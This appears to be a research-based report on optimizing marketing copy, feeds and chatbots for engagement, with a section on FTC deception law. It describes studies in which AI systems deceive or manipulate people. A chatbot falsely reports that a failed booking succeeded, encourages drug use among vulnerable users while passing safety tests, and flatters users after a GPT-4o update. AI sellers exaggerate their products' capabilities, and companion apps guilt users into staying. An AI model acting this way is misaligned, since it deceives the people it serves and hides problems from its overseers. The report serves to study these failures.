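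These rates can vary even without training. The untrained Llama model had the same task in both experiments, but the share of its posts with unsupported numbers was 7.78% in one and 5.86% in the other. Llama's apparent improvement may therefore be mostly luck. The evidence for Qwen's increase is stronger, because text feedback also raised its rate with the second audience, from 2.70% to 4.79%, although rejection fine-tuning did not.

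ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for 2026, and El and Zou's abstract there repeats the same headline figures. The strongest remaining results are that Qwen added numbers and that populist language increased in all eight election comparisons. GPT-4o identified populism by charged phrases such as "take back", so this increase is another change in style. The experiments show that training on an audience's choices can make copy more appealing and change its rhetoric, and that it sometimes adds unsupported numbers, but they do not establish that it makes sales pitches more deceptive.

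### Can a model learn from something other than the words?

El and Zou's shoppers compared two pitches for the same product at the same time. Most companies also have data from years of old campaigns, in which the product, season and audience changed along with the wording. Such changes can be confounders, meaning that they affect both the wording and the response, so a phrase can seem to work when it merely appeared in favourable circumstances. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (by Erfan Loghmani of the University of Washington) gives the hypothetical example of a model trained on past Airbnb listings. Listings that contain "affordable" get more bookings because they are cheap, so the model learns to use the word and may then write "affordable" in the title for a luxury property. Training on sales would then produce a false claim, even though deception had not increased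 sales in the training data.

Loghmani demonstrated the mechanism with answers from a question-and-answer site for academics. Questions and answers posted on Mondays got higher scores than those posted on Fridays, probably because more people visited the site early in the week. He added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer, trained models on the data, and had them answer 3,000 new questions.

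| Model | Answers containing "Happy" |
|---|---|
| Before training | 1.1% |
| Trained to imitate the answers | 13.7% |
| Trained with DPO to prefer higher-scoring answers | 21.2% |

About one in seven answers in the data came from a Monday, so the imitating model used the greeting about as often as it appeared in the data. The model trained with DPO used it more often, because the greeting appeared more often in the higher-scoring answer of a pair. Loghmani added the greeting after the scoring, so it had no effect on the scores.

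Upworthy's data has a similar problem if someone compares headlines across months rather than within each test. The average click-through rate rose and fell for headlines of all kinds, so a model could learn to imitate whatever Upworthy was writing about in a good month. Comparing headlines within the same test removes this problem, provided Upworthy assigned visitors to headlines at random. The advertising data behind AdLlama may be less reliable, because Facebook's delivery system can show different ads to different kinds of people.

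Confounding and reward hacking need different solutions. A proper A/B test will reveal the mistake when "affordable" only appears to increase bookings, but if a deceptive subject line really does get more opens, better experiments will just confirm that it works.

### Is training necessary?

A model can also produce deceptive material when merely prompted to increase sales. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four models write the code for parts of online shops, such as shopping carts, deal banners and membership cancellation forms. Some prompts listed business goals, including maximizing revenue, conversion and time on the site. Others listed principles of good design for users or gave no priorities, and none of these three kinds of prompt included an instruction to deceive.

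Four interaction designers examined 1,080 components and found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of them. Compared with the neutral prompt, prompts with business goals raised the share by 15.8 percentage points, and prompts with user-centred principles lowered it by 5.8 points. The three groups were equally large, which implies rates of about 68% with business goals, 52% with the neutral prompt and 47% with user-centred principles. A follow-up study examined another 216 components.

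The figures are high partly because "deceptive design" is a broad category here. It includes using colour to draw people towards one choice, showing a product's rating without the number of reviews, and not explaining on a sign-up form how the shop will use an email address. More than 30 components, such as a shopping cart without a button for removing items, left customers no way to undo a step. Such a cart would annoy a real shop's customers, but the model may simply have written an incomplete one. The 55.8% is not comparable with El and Zou's 2%, which was meant to cover misleading sales claims. The increase when the prompt mentioned business goals is more informative, because the designers applied the same categories to every group.

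In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied AI sellers that could see how well their copy performed. The sellers wrote descriptions in an online marketplace for twenty real programs, ten that collect data from Amazon and ten that collect it from Instagram. Other AI agents chose a program from those descriptions alone. Each seller had an accurate example of its program's output. Its instructions were to get selected more often, and they did not mention honesty or exaggeration.

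After each round, the sellers saw every description and how often the buyers had chosen each program, and could then rewrite their own descriptions, up to 19 times in all. The researchers did not train the models during the experiment, and the sellers had no memory of earlier rounds. But the sellers still got feedback from the buyers' choices, much as a copywriter does from an A/B test.

For each site, the researchers had already run all the programs on 30 products or accounts, looking for 12 pieces of information about each, such as a product's price or an account's number of followers. They therefore knew which of the 360 questions each program could answer. This let them check a seller's claims against both the example it had seen and what its program did, whereas El and Zou could only compare pitches with a product description.

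In all 20 markets, the sellers ended up claiming that their programs could supply more kinds of information than the original descriptions had. The exaggeration stayed mild when the seller was Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose final descriptions averaged at most 0.8 claims that went beyond the evidence the seller had seen. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average was 4.7 for Amazon programs and 3.3 for Instagram programs.

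One of the Amazon programs was a database of sellers' contact details, which could not answer any of the 360 questions. Its Gemini seller at first described it fairly accurately, and no buyer chose it. In the fourth round, the seller presented it as a tool for collecting product data, and buyers began to choose it, up to 53 times in a round. The seller twice went back to describing it as a contact database, and each time buyers stopped choosing it until the seller copied its competitors' descriptions again. In the markets with the same buyer and the four other seller models, the sellers were plainly describing the program as a contact database by the end, and nobody chose it.

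The Gemini sellers copied one another so closely that buyers could no longer tell the programs apart. The buyers usually took the first program on a randomly ordered list. On Amazon, they went from choosing a program that could supply the answer for about 89% of questions to 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. On Instagram, the share fell from 77% to 40%.

Competition sometimes made the descriptions more useful. In 11 of the 16 markets with the four other models, buyers were by the end choosing a suitable program more often than they had with the original descriptions. Sellers had replaced vague promises with lists of what their programs returned, which helped buyers find the right one. As with the shopping platform's product descriptions, competition for customers can make copy more informative.

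Tang and colleagues' experiment provides stronger evidence of false claims than El and Zou's, because the differences are large and the researchers could check the facts. But its buyers were AI agents that could not see reviews, prices or a seller's name, and had no memory of earlier purchases. Real shops give people other information, and a customer who gets no answer can complain or avoid that seller next time.

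### Which remedies have measured support?

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep the benefits of optimization while reducing clickbait or deception. The evidence for them ranges from a large measured effect on false claims to a handful of examples.

| Remedy | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the seller to claim only what the product does (Tang and colleagues) | Ten-round reruns of one Amazon market | Unsupported claims per description: 0.8, against 3.9 without the instruction |
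| Put human values in the prompt (Chen and colleagues) | 216 shop components | Fewer deceptive designs than with the other prompts |
| Train with tested explanations of why headlines work (*From What Works to Why It Works*) | Human evaluators | Preferred 38% to 31.5% over standard training, with less clickbait |
| Subtract the effect of known confounders (*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*) | Simulations | Models learned true causes better |
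| Penalize clickbait while the model writes (Aperstein and colleagues) | Example headlines | No human ratings or click test |

The honesty instruction is the best-supported way to reduce false claims. Tang and colleagues added one sentence telling sellers to describe only what their programs returned. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, buyers then chose a suitable program for 94% of the questions, compared with 41% under the original instructions. Telling the seller instead that its revenue depended entirely on being chosen lowered the figure to 30%. Neither sentence made much difference with GPT-5.6 Sol, which exaggerated little anyway.

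Such instructions are easy to add, but they do not always work. El and Zou's models were also told to stay true to the product description, yet some of their pitches broke this rule both before and after training. Tang and colleagues cite a simulated market in which merchant agents invented product features even when told to be honest. The seller also writes the instructions, so a seller that profits from exaggeration can leave out the requirement to be honest.

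In Chen and colleagues' second study, a prompt that incorporated human values reduced deceptive designs more than either advice about usability or an explicit instruction to avoid them, although the study used only two models and six kinds of component. Removing deceptive elements from an existing design seems harder. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier test in which GPT-4o was used to make parts of websites less manipulative, but it removed the code behind possible dark patterns in only 45% of cases and sometimes added new ones.

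The remedy in *From What Works to Why It Works* is to give the headline writer explanations of why headlines won, along with the examples, during training. This should help it learn the reason for a win instead of repeating a word that winners happened to contain. To produce the explanations, a language model reads small batches of headline pairs and suggests why the winners won, for instance because they focused on a person or included a detail that mattered to the audience. Many of these guesses will be wrong, so the researchers test whether each one improves the headlines that the model generates across the whole training set, then search for the combination that works best. β still limits how far the model moves from its original writing, and the explanations influence how its writing changes.

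Among evaluators who preferred one headline, about 55% chose the new method's, a modest improvement. The gain was largest when training data was scarce, and Sudhir reports much better engagement scores than standard training with only a quarter of the tests. None of the alternatives, including a direct penalty for clickbait, improved every measure. But the explanations can include curiosity gaps, which other researchers count as clickbait when a headline withholds an essential fact. The method also rewards whatever improves headlines on the chosen measures, so the explanation "readers respond to deadlines" could pass the test even if the deadlines were false.

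Loghmani's correction for confounding is simpler. Suppose the boot shop's emails with "gift" in the subject line get a 26% open rate and its other emails get 20%, but all the "gift" emails went out in December, when every email does better. Subtracting each month's average open rate before training removes December's advantage from the word's apparent effect. This works only for confounders the company knows about and has recorded. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* also found that models trained on historical data need stronger limits on what they learn from it, and that these limits generally need to be stronger for larger models.

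Aperstein and colleagues leave the main model unchanged and intervene as it writes. At each step, one small model estimates how much a possible next word would make the headline engaging, and another estimates how likely it would make the headline to be clickbait. The system ranks each word by

log(original probability) + λ₁ × (engagement score) − λ₂ × (clickbait score).

Suppose "delay" starts out twice as likely as "shocking". "Shocking" has an engagement score of 0.8 and a clickbait score of 0.9, while "delay" has an engagement score of 0.2 and a clickbait score of 0.1. An engagement weight of 0.5 with no clickbait penalty makes "delay" about 1.5 times as likely as "shocking". Adding a clickbait penalty with a weight of 1 makes it 3.3 times as likely.

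The clickbait detector separated ordinary headlines from clickbait almost perfectly, but the task was easy because the ordinary headlines came from Reuters and GPT-4o-mini had written all the clickbait. The detector may have learned to recognize that model's style. The sample rewrites are also discouraging. With the clickbait penalty, a headline about a $450 million Pentagon contract became "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" This version omits the amount and hints at a controversy that the original headline did not mention, while the version without the penalty kept the amount.

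The clickbait penalty, like the count of the word "shocking", measures how a headline sounds. It would do little to prevent the boot shop's false claim that its boots come from Italy, because that claim sounds ordinary.

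## What happened when feeds and chatbots were tuned for engagement?

Companies that tune feeds and chatbots for engagement can increase it without giving users more of what they want. Engagement here means any user action a company can count, such as clicking, replying, giving a thumbs-up or coming back the next day. Because a feed or chatbot interacts with the same person many times, users' habits can change over time, and the system can learn about them.

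### What did Twitter's algorithm choose?

In early 2023, Twitter (now X) offered its users two feeds. One listed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In the other, an algorithm chose posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether the user would retweet a post or stay on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two feeds for 806 US users.

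A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Comparing two feeds for the same person matters because a feed full of angry tweets may only reflect the person's decision to follow accounts that post them.

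The table shows how the algorithm's feed differed from the newest-first feed, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings normally vary).

| Participants' rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side afterwards | −0.17 |
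| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Wants to see political tweets like this | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the algorithm's average tweet angrier than about 68% of the tweets in the other feed. Most of the other differences are small.

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so its predictions of engagement partly reflected what they wanted. It did worse on politics, where it picked angrier tweets that users were less keen to see. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, but they could not have revealed the problem with political tweets, because time spent on an infuriating post counts the same as time spent on an enjoyable one.

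Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same 20 or so tweets by what each person said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Asking people what they want reduces some effects of engagement ranking, but it may give them a more one-sided feed. A platform with thousands of posts to choose from might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

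The audit measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time, so it does not show lasting political effects. Its participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking did not significantly affect users' hostility to the other side over up to three months.

Facebook tried to reduce clickbait by looking at what people did after they clicked. In August 2014, it announced that it would consider how long people spent reading an article before they returned to Facebook, and how many of those who clicked also liked, shared or discussed it. Two years later, it added a filter that recognized phrases common in clickbait headlines. Reading time is more informative than headline phrases because it depends on whether the article kept the reader's interest. But neither would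 catch a false claim that readers believe, such as the boot shop's "Italian-made boots".

### How did Google measure a delayed cost?

Google faced a similar problem with the ads beside its search results. Showing more ads brings in more clicks at first, but people who see many poor ads may learn to ignore them all. Google's researchers call this ads blindness. An ordinary A/B test misses most of it because the test ends before people's habits change.

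Running the test for longer does not solve the problem. Over several months, the seasons and changes to the site also affect how many people click, which can easily hide a small change in habits. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways around this.

In the simpler method, Google randomly divides users into two groups and shows one group the usual ads and the other more ads, often for about three months. Then it shows both groups the same ads, so if the second group now clicks less, the difference must come from what people learned earlier.

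Google gets that result only after the test is over. To follow the change as it happens, it also picks a new random set of users each day and shows them the extra ads for that day only. These users see the same ads that day as the people who have been seeing extra ads for months, so the two groups differ only in what they saw before.

Suppose the extra ads have the following effect (the numbers are invented).

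| Ads shown today | What users saw for the past three months | Clicks per 100 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ads | Usual ads | 8.0 |
| Extra ads | Usual ads | 9.0 |
| Extra ads | Extra ads | 7.2 |

In a one-day test, which compares the first two rows, the extra ads get 12.5% more clicks. The last two rows show that experience with the extra ads makes people click 20% less. Once everybody has that experience, Google gets 10% fewer clicks than it did with the usual ads.

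*Focusing on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold et al., 2015) found that users became more willing to click on ads after seeing or clicking good ones, and less willing after bad ones, where quality included the page an ad led to. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for this. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

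This is some of the best evidence that a company can profit by looking beyond short-term clicks, although it comes from Google's own employees and rests on a few long studies. The method detects only harms that change what users do later, so it misses deception that people never discover. Hohnhold and colleagues also found changes to the user interface much harder to predict than changes in ad quality, so their model is of limited use for studying dark patterns.

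Other companies can use the same approach. A shop that suspects its urgent subject lines are tiring readers could use them for a random half of its mailing list for three months, then send everyone the same plain email and compare how many people in each half open it. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes long-term experiments that LinkedIn designed because engagement and revenue often conflict.

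A recent experiment on Facebook suggests that clicks on ads can also reflect a good match between the user and the product. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 users install a browser extension that either hid most ads or replaced targeted ads with untargeted ones. Without targeting, people clicked on far fewer ads and used Facebook less in the long run. The researchers conclude that targeting shows people ads that suit them better. Their argument is partly circular because it treats engagement as a sign of value. But if targeting mainly exploited people, one might expect it to drive them away from Facebook, and they instead used Facebook less without it. Hiding 82% of the ads increased time on the site by only 6%, so most users apparently don't mind the ads very much.

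### What does a chatbot learn from users' approval?

Unlike a feed, which can only choose among posts that other people have written, a chatbot writes a new reply for each user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a chatbot learns from its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and had other language models play the users.

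In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations with the chatbot, and training made it more likely to give replies like those rated well and less likely to give replies like those rated badly. The next round used the retrained chatbot. Unlike direct preference optimization, this method does not need pairs of replies to the same message, so it suits the feedback that chatbot companies get for free.

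The researchers designed situations in which some users would reward bad behaviour. In one, the booking system failed when the chatbot tried to book a ticket. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if told about it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of the trip. In conversations resembling therapy, users who wanted to take drugs or steal gave good ratings for encouragement, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. Before training, it had behaved well in nearly all these situations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

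Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging their drug use, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of the therapy experiment in which only 2% of users did. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use among those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

To see why, suppose that 2% of users depend heavily on the chatbot and like encouragement, while the other 98% prefer honest advice. The percentages for how often each group gives a thumbs-up are invented.

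| The chatbot's behaviour | Dependent users (2%) | Other users (98%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 30% | 70% | 69.2% |
| Encourages everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only dependent users | 90% | 70% | 70.4% |

Encouraging every user would sharply lower a chatbot's ratings, so a chatbot that couldn't tell users apart would learn to be honest. If it can tell them apart, it gets the highest ratings by encouraging some and being honest with the rest. An A/B test would record a gain of 1.2 percentage points but wouldn't show that all of it came from the most vulnerable users.

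The experiment made it easy for the chatbot to tell users apart, because each conversation came with background information suggesting whether the user was gullible or independent. Real chatbots have to infer this from what people write, though long conversations and stored memories give them plenty of evidence. The simulated ratings are a bigger weakness. Williams and colleagues argue that the ratings are realistic for at least a small minority of people, but did not test this on real users.

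Adding ordinary safety training did little to stop the manipulation, but it improved the chatbots' scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes led the chatbots to manipulate people more subtly. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

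### Why did OpenAI release a sycophantic ChatGPT?

Five months after that study appeared, OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually candid account of what went wrong.

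OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, it added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment, so the case does not establish how much the ratings contributed.

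Before the release, OpenAI put the model through three kinds of check that bear on its behaviour:

- **Automated tests.** The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- **A/B tests.** A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how people use the product.
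- **Expert testers.** Some employees who tried the model thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

OpenAI trusted favourable A/B test results over its testers' vague unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The tests were a weak safeguard because they relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped to train the model. If people reward flattery, a model that learns to flatter them will also do well in the tests.

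In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to the new version every day. The update therefore seems to have done better than the old version on engagement as well as approval.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to employees' hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over problems like deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B tests look good. Users noticed the GPT-4o problem quickly because the flattery was obvious. A model that flattered only a few susceptible people, like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment, could stay in use much longer.

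### How do companion apps respond to a goodbye?

Companion apps offer chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined 1,200 farewells from users on six popular apps. More than a third of the chatbots' replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking, such as making them feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they were about to miss.

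The researchers then tested such replies in controlled conversations. After saying goodbye, people engaged up to 14 times as much when they received the most effective of these replies as when they received an ordinary farewell. Few people say much after an ordinary farewell, so even a short exchange is a large relative increase.

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Hints about something they might miss made them curious, much like a curiosity-gap headline or the dating-site emails in the Federal Trade Commission's case against Match. Guilt and pressure made some people angry, and they often replied briefly to correct the chatbot. A company that counted messages would record those angry replies as engagement too. The study does not show that anyone trained the apps to use these tactics. The chatbots may have learned clingy farewells from fiction, or from instructions to act like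 a devoted partner.

Studies of heavier use suggest the same thing but cannot separate cause from effect. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations lasted more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. They also lasted longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Such messages may keep people talking, or they may be more common among people who would have talked for hours anyway. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users twice and linked sustained companionship with a chatbot to less human contact and lower well-being, but lonely people may also be more likely to turn to a chatbot.

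A randomized experiment had more reassuring results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with a companion chatbot or to play word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 22% of those in the chatbot group who answered a follow-up survey said they had carried on with their task, compared with 62% in the word-game group. For a typical person, a companion chatbot may be less habit-forming than a word puzzle. However, the experiment had only 65 respondents in each group, so it could easily miss an effect on a small minority. It also assigned people to the chatbot at random, whereas the people most attached to companion apps sought them out.

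### What does advertising in chatbots optimize?

Advertising now gives chatbot companies a more direct commercial reason to influence their users. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By 21 October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number in late August at 20,000. Ad revenue is still modest for a product of this size. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August, which is less than a dollar a year for each weekly user.

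In January, OpenAI published *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which sets out the principles that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that they appear separately with clear labels, and that the company does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes two separate systems. One writes the answer. The other processes the conversation, finds ads that might suit it, checks them for relevance and likely engagement, and runs an auction. The winning ad appears below the answer.

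The ad system does optimize for people's responses. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that it selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes", and that advertisers can ask it to aim for clicks or conversions. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) introduced the option to pay by the click in May. OpenAI's promise therefore covers the answers and the time people spend, but not the ads, which work much like those on Facebook or Google and also use the conversation to infer what the user wants.

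Critics doubt that the separation will last. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model's answers if a company trained it to generate advertising revenue. OpenAI says it does not do this, and nothing in the published descriptions contradicts it. But separating the systems does not remove a weaker incentive. Longer and more frequent conversations create more places to show ads, so anything that brings people back to ChatGPT also increases ad revenue.

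In January, OpenAI said ads could not appear near sensitive topics such as health. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company was accepting some health and finance ads and had changed its ad rules four times since March. Accepting health ads does not necessarily mean showing them in conversations about health, but the rules are less simple than they were.

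Two newer features make chatbot ads more relevant to AI manipulation. In September, OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* a test of "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that represent a business and talk to people who click on its ad. Unlike a subject line, a sponsored agent can answer a customer's doubts. And since October, ChatGPT's ad system has automatically changed ads unless the advertiser opts out, as Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default*. In Meta's trial of AI-written ads, the main safeguard was that advertisers had to select each version themselves. If ChatGPT's automatic changes extend to an ad's claims, advertisers will keep that safeguard only by opting out.

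### What if the sponsor could influence the answer?

Experiments show what could happen if a company stopped separating ads from answers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people who regularly read ebooks to choose a book from a real catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading language models.

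The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
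| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would give 20%. Talking to a chatbot made little difference unless it had instructions to promote the sponsored books, so the persuasion mattered much more than the format. The five models did not differ significantly.

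With labels that gave an explicit warning, the share of participants who chose a sponsored book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. Hiding the promotion made it less effective, presumably because the chatbot had to be less enthusiastic. A company that wanted the most sales would therefore do better to promote its products openly and enthusiastically, at least in a single conversation.

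The participants were not obviously worse off. They could exchange their book for $1, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, so a few people did feel misled. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were as good as the rest. Real sponsors may have worse or more expensive products.

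In an earlier test, most of the 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle instruction to favour it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test on 12 models and got similar results. It also found that users could defeat the sponsored recommendations with a request of about thirty tokens for a table comparing the options. A table puts the prices side by side, which makes a flight at double the price hard to recommend. But people have to think of asking for one, and few of Salvi and colleagues' participants noticed that they had any reason to.

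## How do the FTC and the CAN-SPAM Act decide that a message is deceptive?

Under US law, whether a marketing message is deceptive depends mainly on the impression it is likely to leave on a reasonable consumer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces two federal laws that apply to subject lines. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive and unfair business practices. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 regulates commercial email and bans misleading subject lines.

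### What makes a message deceptive?

In its *Policy Statement on Deception*, the FTC (1983) explained that it looks for three things:

1. The seller makes a claim, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The consumers it would mislead are interpreting the message reasonably.
3. The misleading point is material, which means that it is likely to affect their choice or conduct regarding a product.

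The FTC decides what an ad claims by considering the net impression of the whole ad rather than each sentence separately. For example, the label on Listerine mouthwash put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a list of uses that included colds and sore throats. The FTC concluded that together these implied Listerine could prevent or cure colds.

If an ad has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one, even if most consumers take the true one. Misleading "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough, though the FTC does not give a percentage. A seller is not responsible for every foolish misreading. The FTC's example is a customer who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

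If a seller aims a message at a particular group, such as children or people with a terminal illness, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. This matters when software chooses a different message for each person. A company whose system learned to send exaggerated cure claims only to very ill people could not defend the claims by arguing that healthy readers would not believe them.

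The FTC generally ignores puffery, such as "The best boots you'll ever wear", because ordinary consumers do not take it seriously. But it rejected one company's argument that calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery, because the phrase made the company's other exaggerated claims more believable. The FTC can also act against a seller for stating an opinion that the seller does not honestly hold.

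The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, along with claims about matters such as cost, safety and how well a product works. "Italian-made boots" is an explicit claim, so the FTC would not normally need a survey to show that customers care where the boots come from. It also would not have to show that Italian boots are better than Portuguese ones, because it takes consumers' preferences as given.

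An objective claim can be deceptive even if it is true. Such a claim usually implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it, so a seller without one has misled the customer about the evidence. Lawyers call the requirement to have this basis substantiation. In El and Zou's experiment, the trained model advertised a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone" although it had no information about the material. A real seller that published this line without checking it could violate Section 5 even if the case was silicone. The rule is especially relevant to language models because they can produce plausible details that nobody at the company has checked.

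None of the three conditions refers to the seller's intent. The FTC also doesn't have to find anyone who believed the false claim, because the message only has to be likely to mislead.

Intent can still make the FTC's case easier. The FTC presumes that a reading of an ad is reasonable if the seller intended it, and that a false claim is material if the seller knew or should have known it was false. Test results can help too. If "Last day for 20% off" gets more opens than an honest line, the deadline probably affected what readers did. The FTC has used companies' internal results in its cases against Credit Karma, Match and Amazon.

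The FTC also accepts part of the argument that reputation keeps sellers honest. It looks more closely before bringing a case about a cheap product that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because the seller wants them to come back. This makes sense for a claim about how a biscuit tastes, but less for a false deadline, because buyers rarely find out that the deadline was false.

### When is a message unfair instead?

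For messages that pressure people without misleading them, the FTC has a separate test of unfairness, which Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Unlike deception, which depends on what people are likely to believe, unfairness depends on harm. For example, the FTC requires sellers of home insulation to disclose a standard measure of how well it works, even if they have said nothing misleading. Without that measure, buyers could not compare products and so could not avoid a bad choice.

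The guilt-trip subject line "You never open our emails. Did we do something wrong?" would probably not count as deceptive, because it makes no claim about the product. It would also be hard to call unfair, because a reader can delete the email and loses very little. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury, but the FTC would still have to show that readers could not reasonably avoid them. The FTC can therefore act much more easily against manipulation that creates false beliefs than against manipulation that relies on guilt or pressure.

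### Can the email correct its own subject line?

Telling customers the truth before they buy usually does not make up for deceiving them at first contact. The FTC has long objected to "door openers", in which a seller uses deception to make that first contact. In a 1976 case, salespeople for Encyclopaedia Britannica got into people's homes by posing as survey researchers or by offering to deliver a gift. Customers learned the truth before they bought anything, but the FTC still found the practice deceptive. It ordered the salespeople to show a card stating the purpose of the visit before they went in.

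The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016) supports this rule with decisions from four federal appeals courts, dated from 1951 to 2014. It also explains that a false impression is material if it leads people to interact with an ad they would otherwise have ignored, even if every claim about the product is true. For ads that look like news stories, a label that readers see only after they click comes too late.

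The same reasoning applies to "Re: your order", even though the trick costs the reader only a few seconds.

The rule leaves some room for argument. In 1983, the FTC wrote only that a deceptive first contact "may" violate the law. It also described an earlier case about a contest, in which it had accepted that an ad's text corrected a possibly misleading headline because nobody could enter without reading the text. A shop could similarly argue that nobody can buy the boots without opening the email. But this argument is weaker for email than for a printed ad, because Congress has specifically banned misleading subject lines.

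### What does CAN-SPAM prohibit?

When Congress passed the Act, it found that many senders put misleading information in subject lines to get people to open their emails, and that recipients lost time as a result. The FTC describes the Act as a ban on deceptive door openers in commercial email. The rule on subject lines, in the U.S. Code's *Other protections for users of commercial electronic mail*, has four parts:

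- **Knowledge.** The sender must have "actual knowledge, or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" that the line would probably mislead people.
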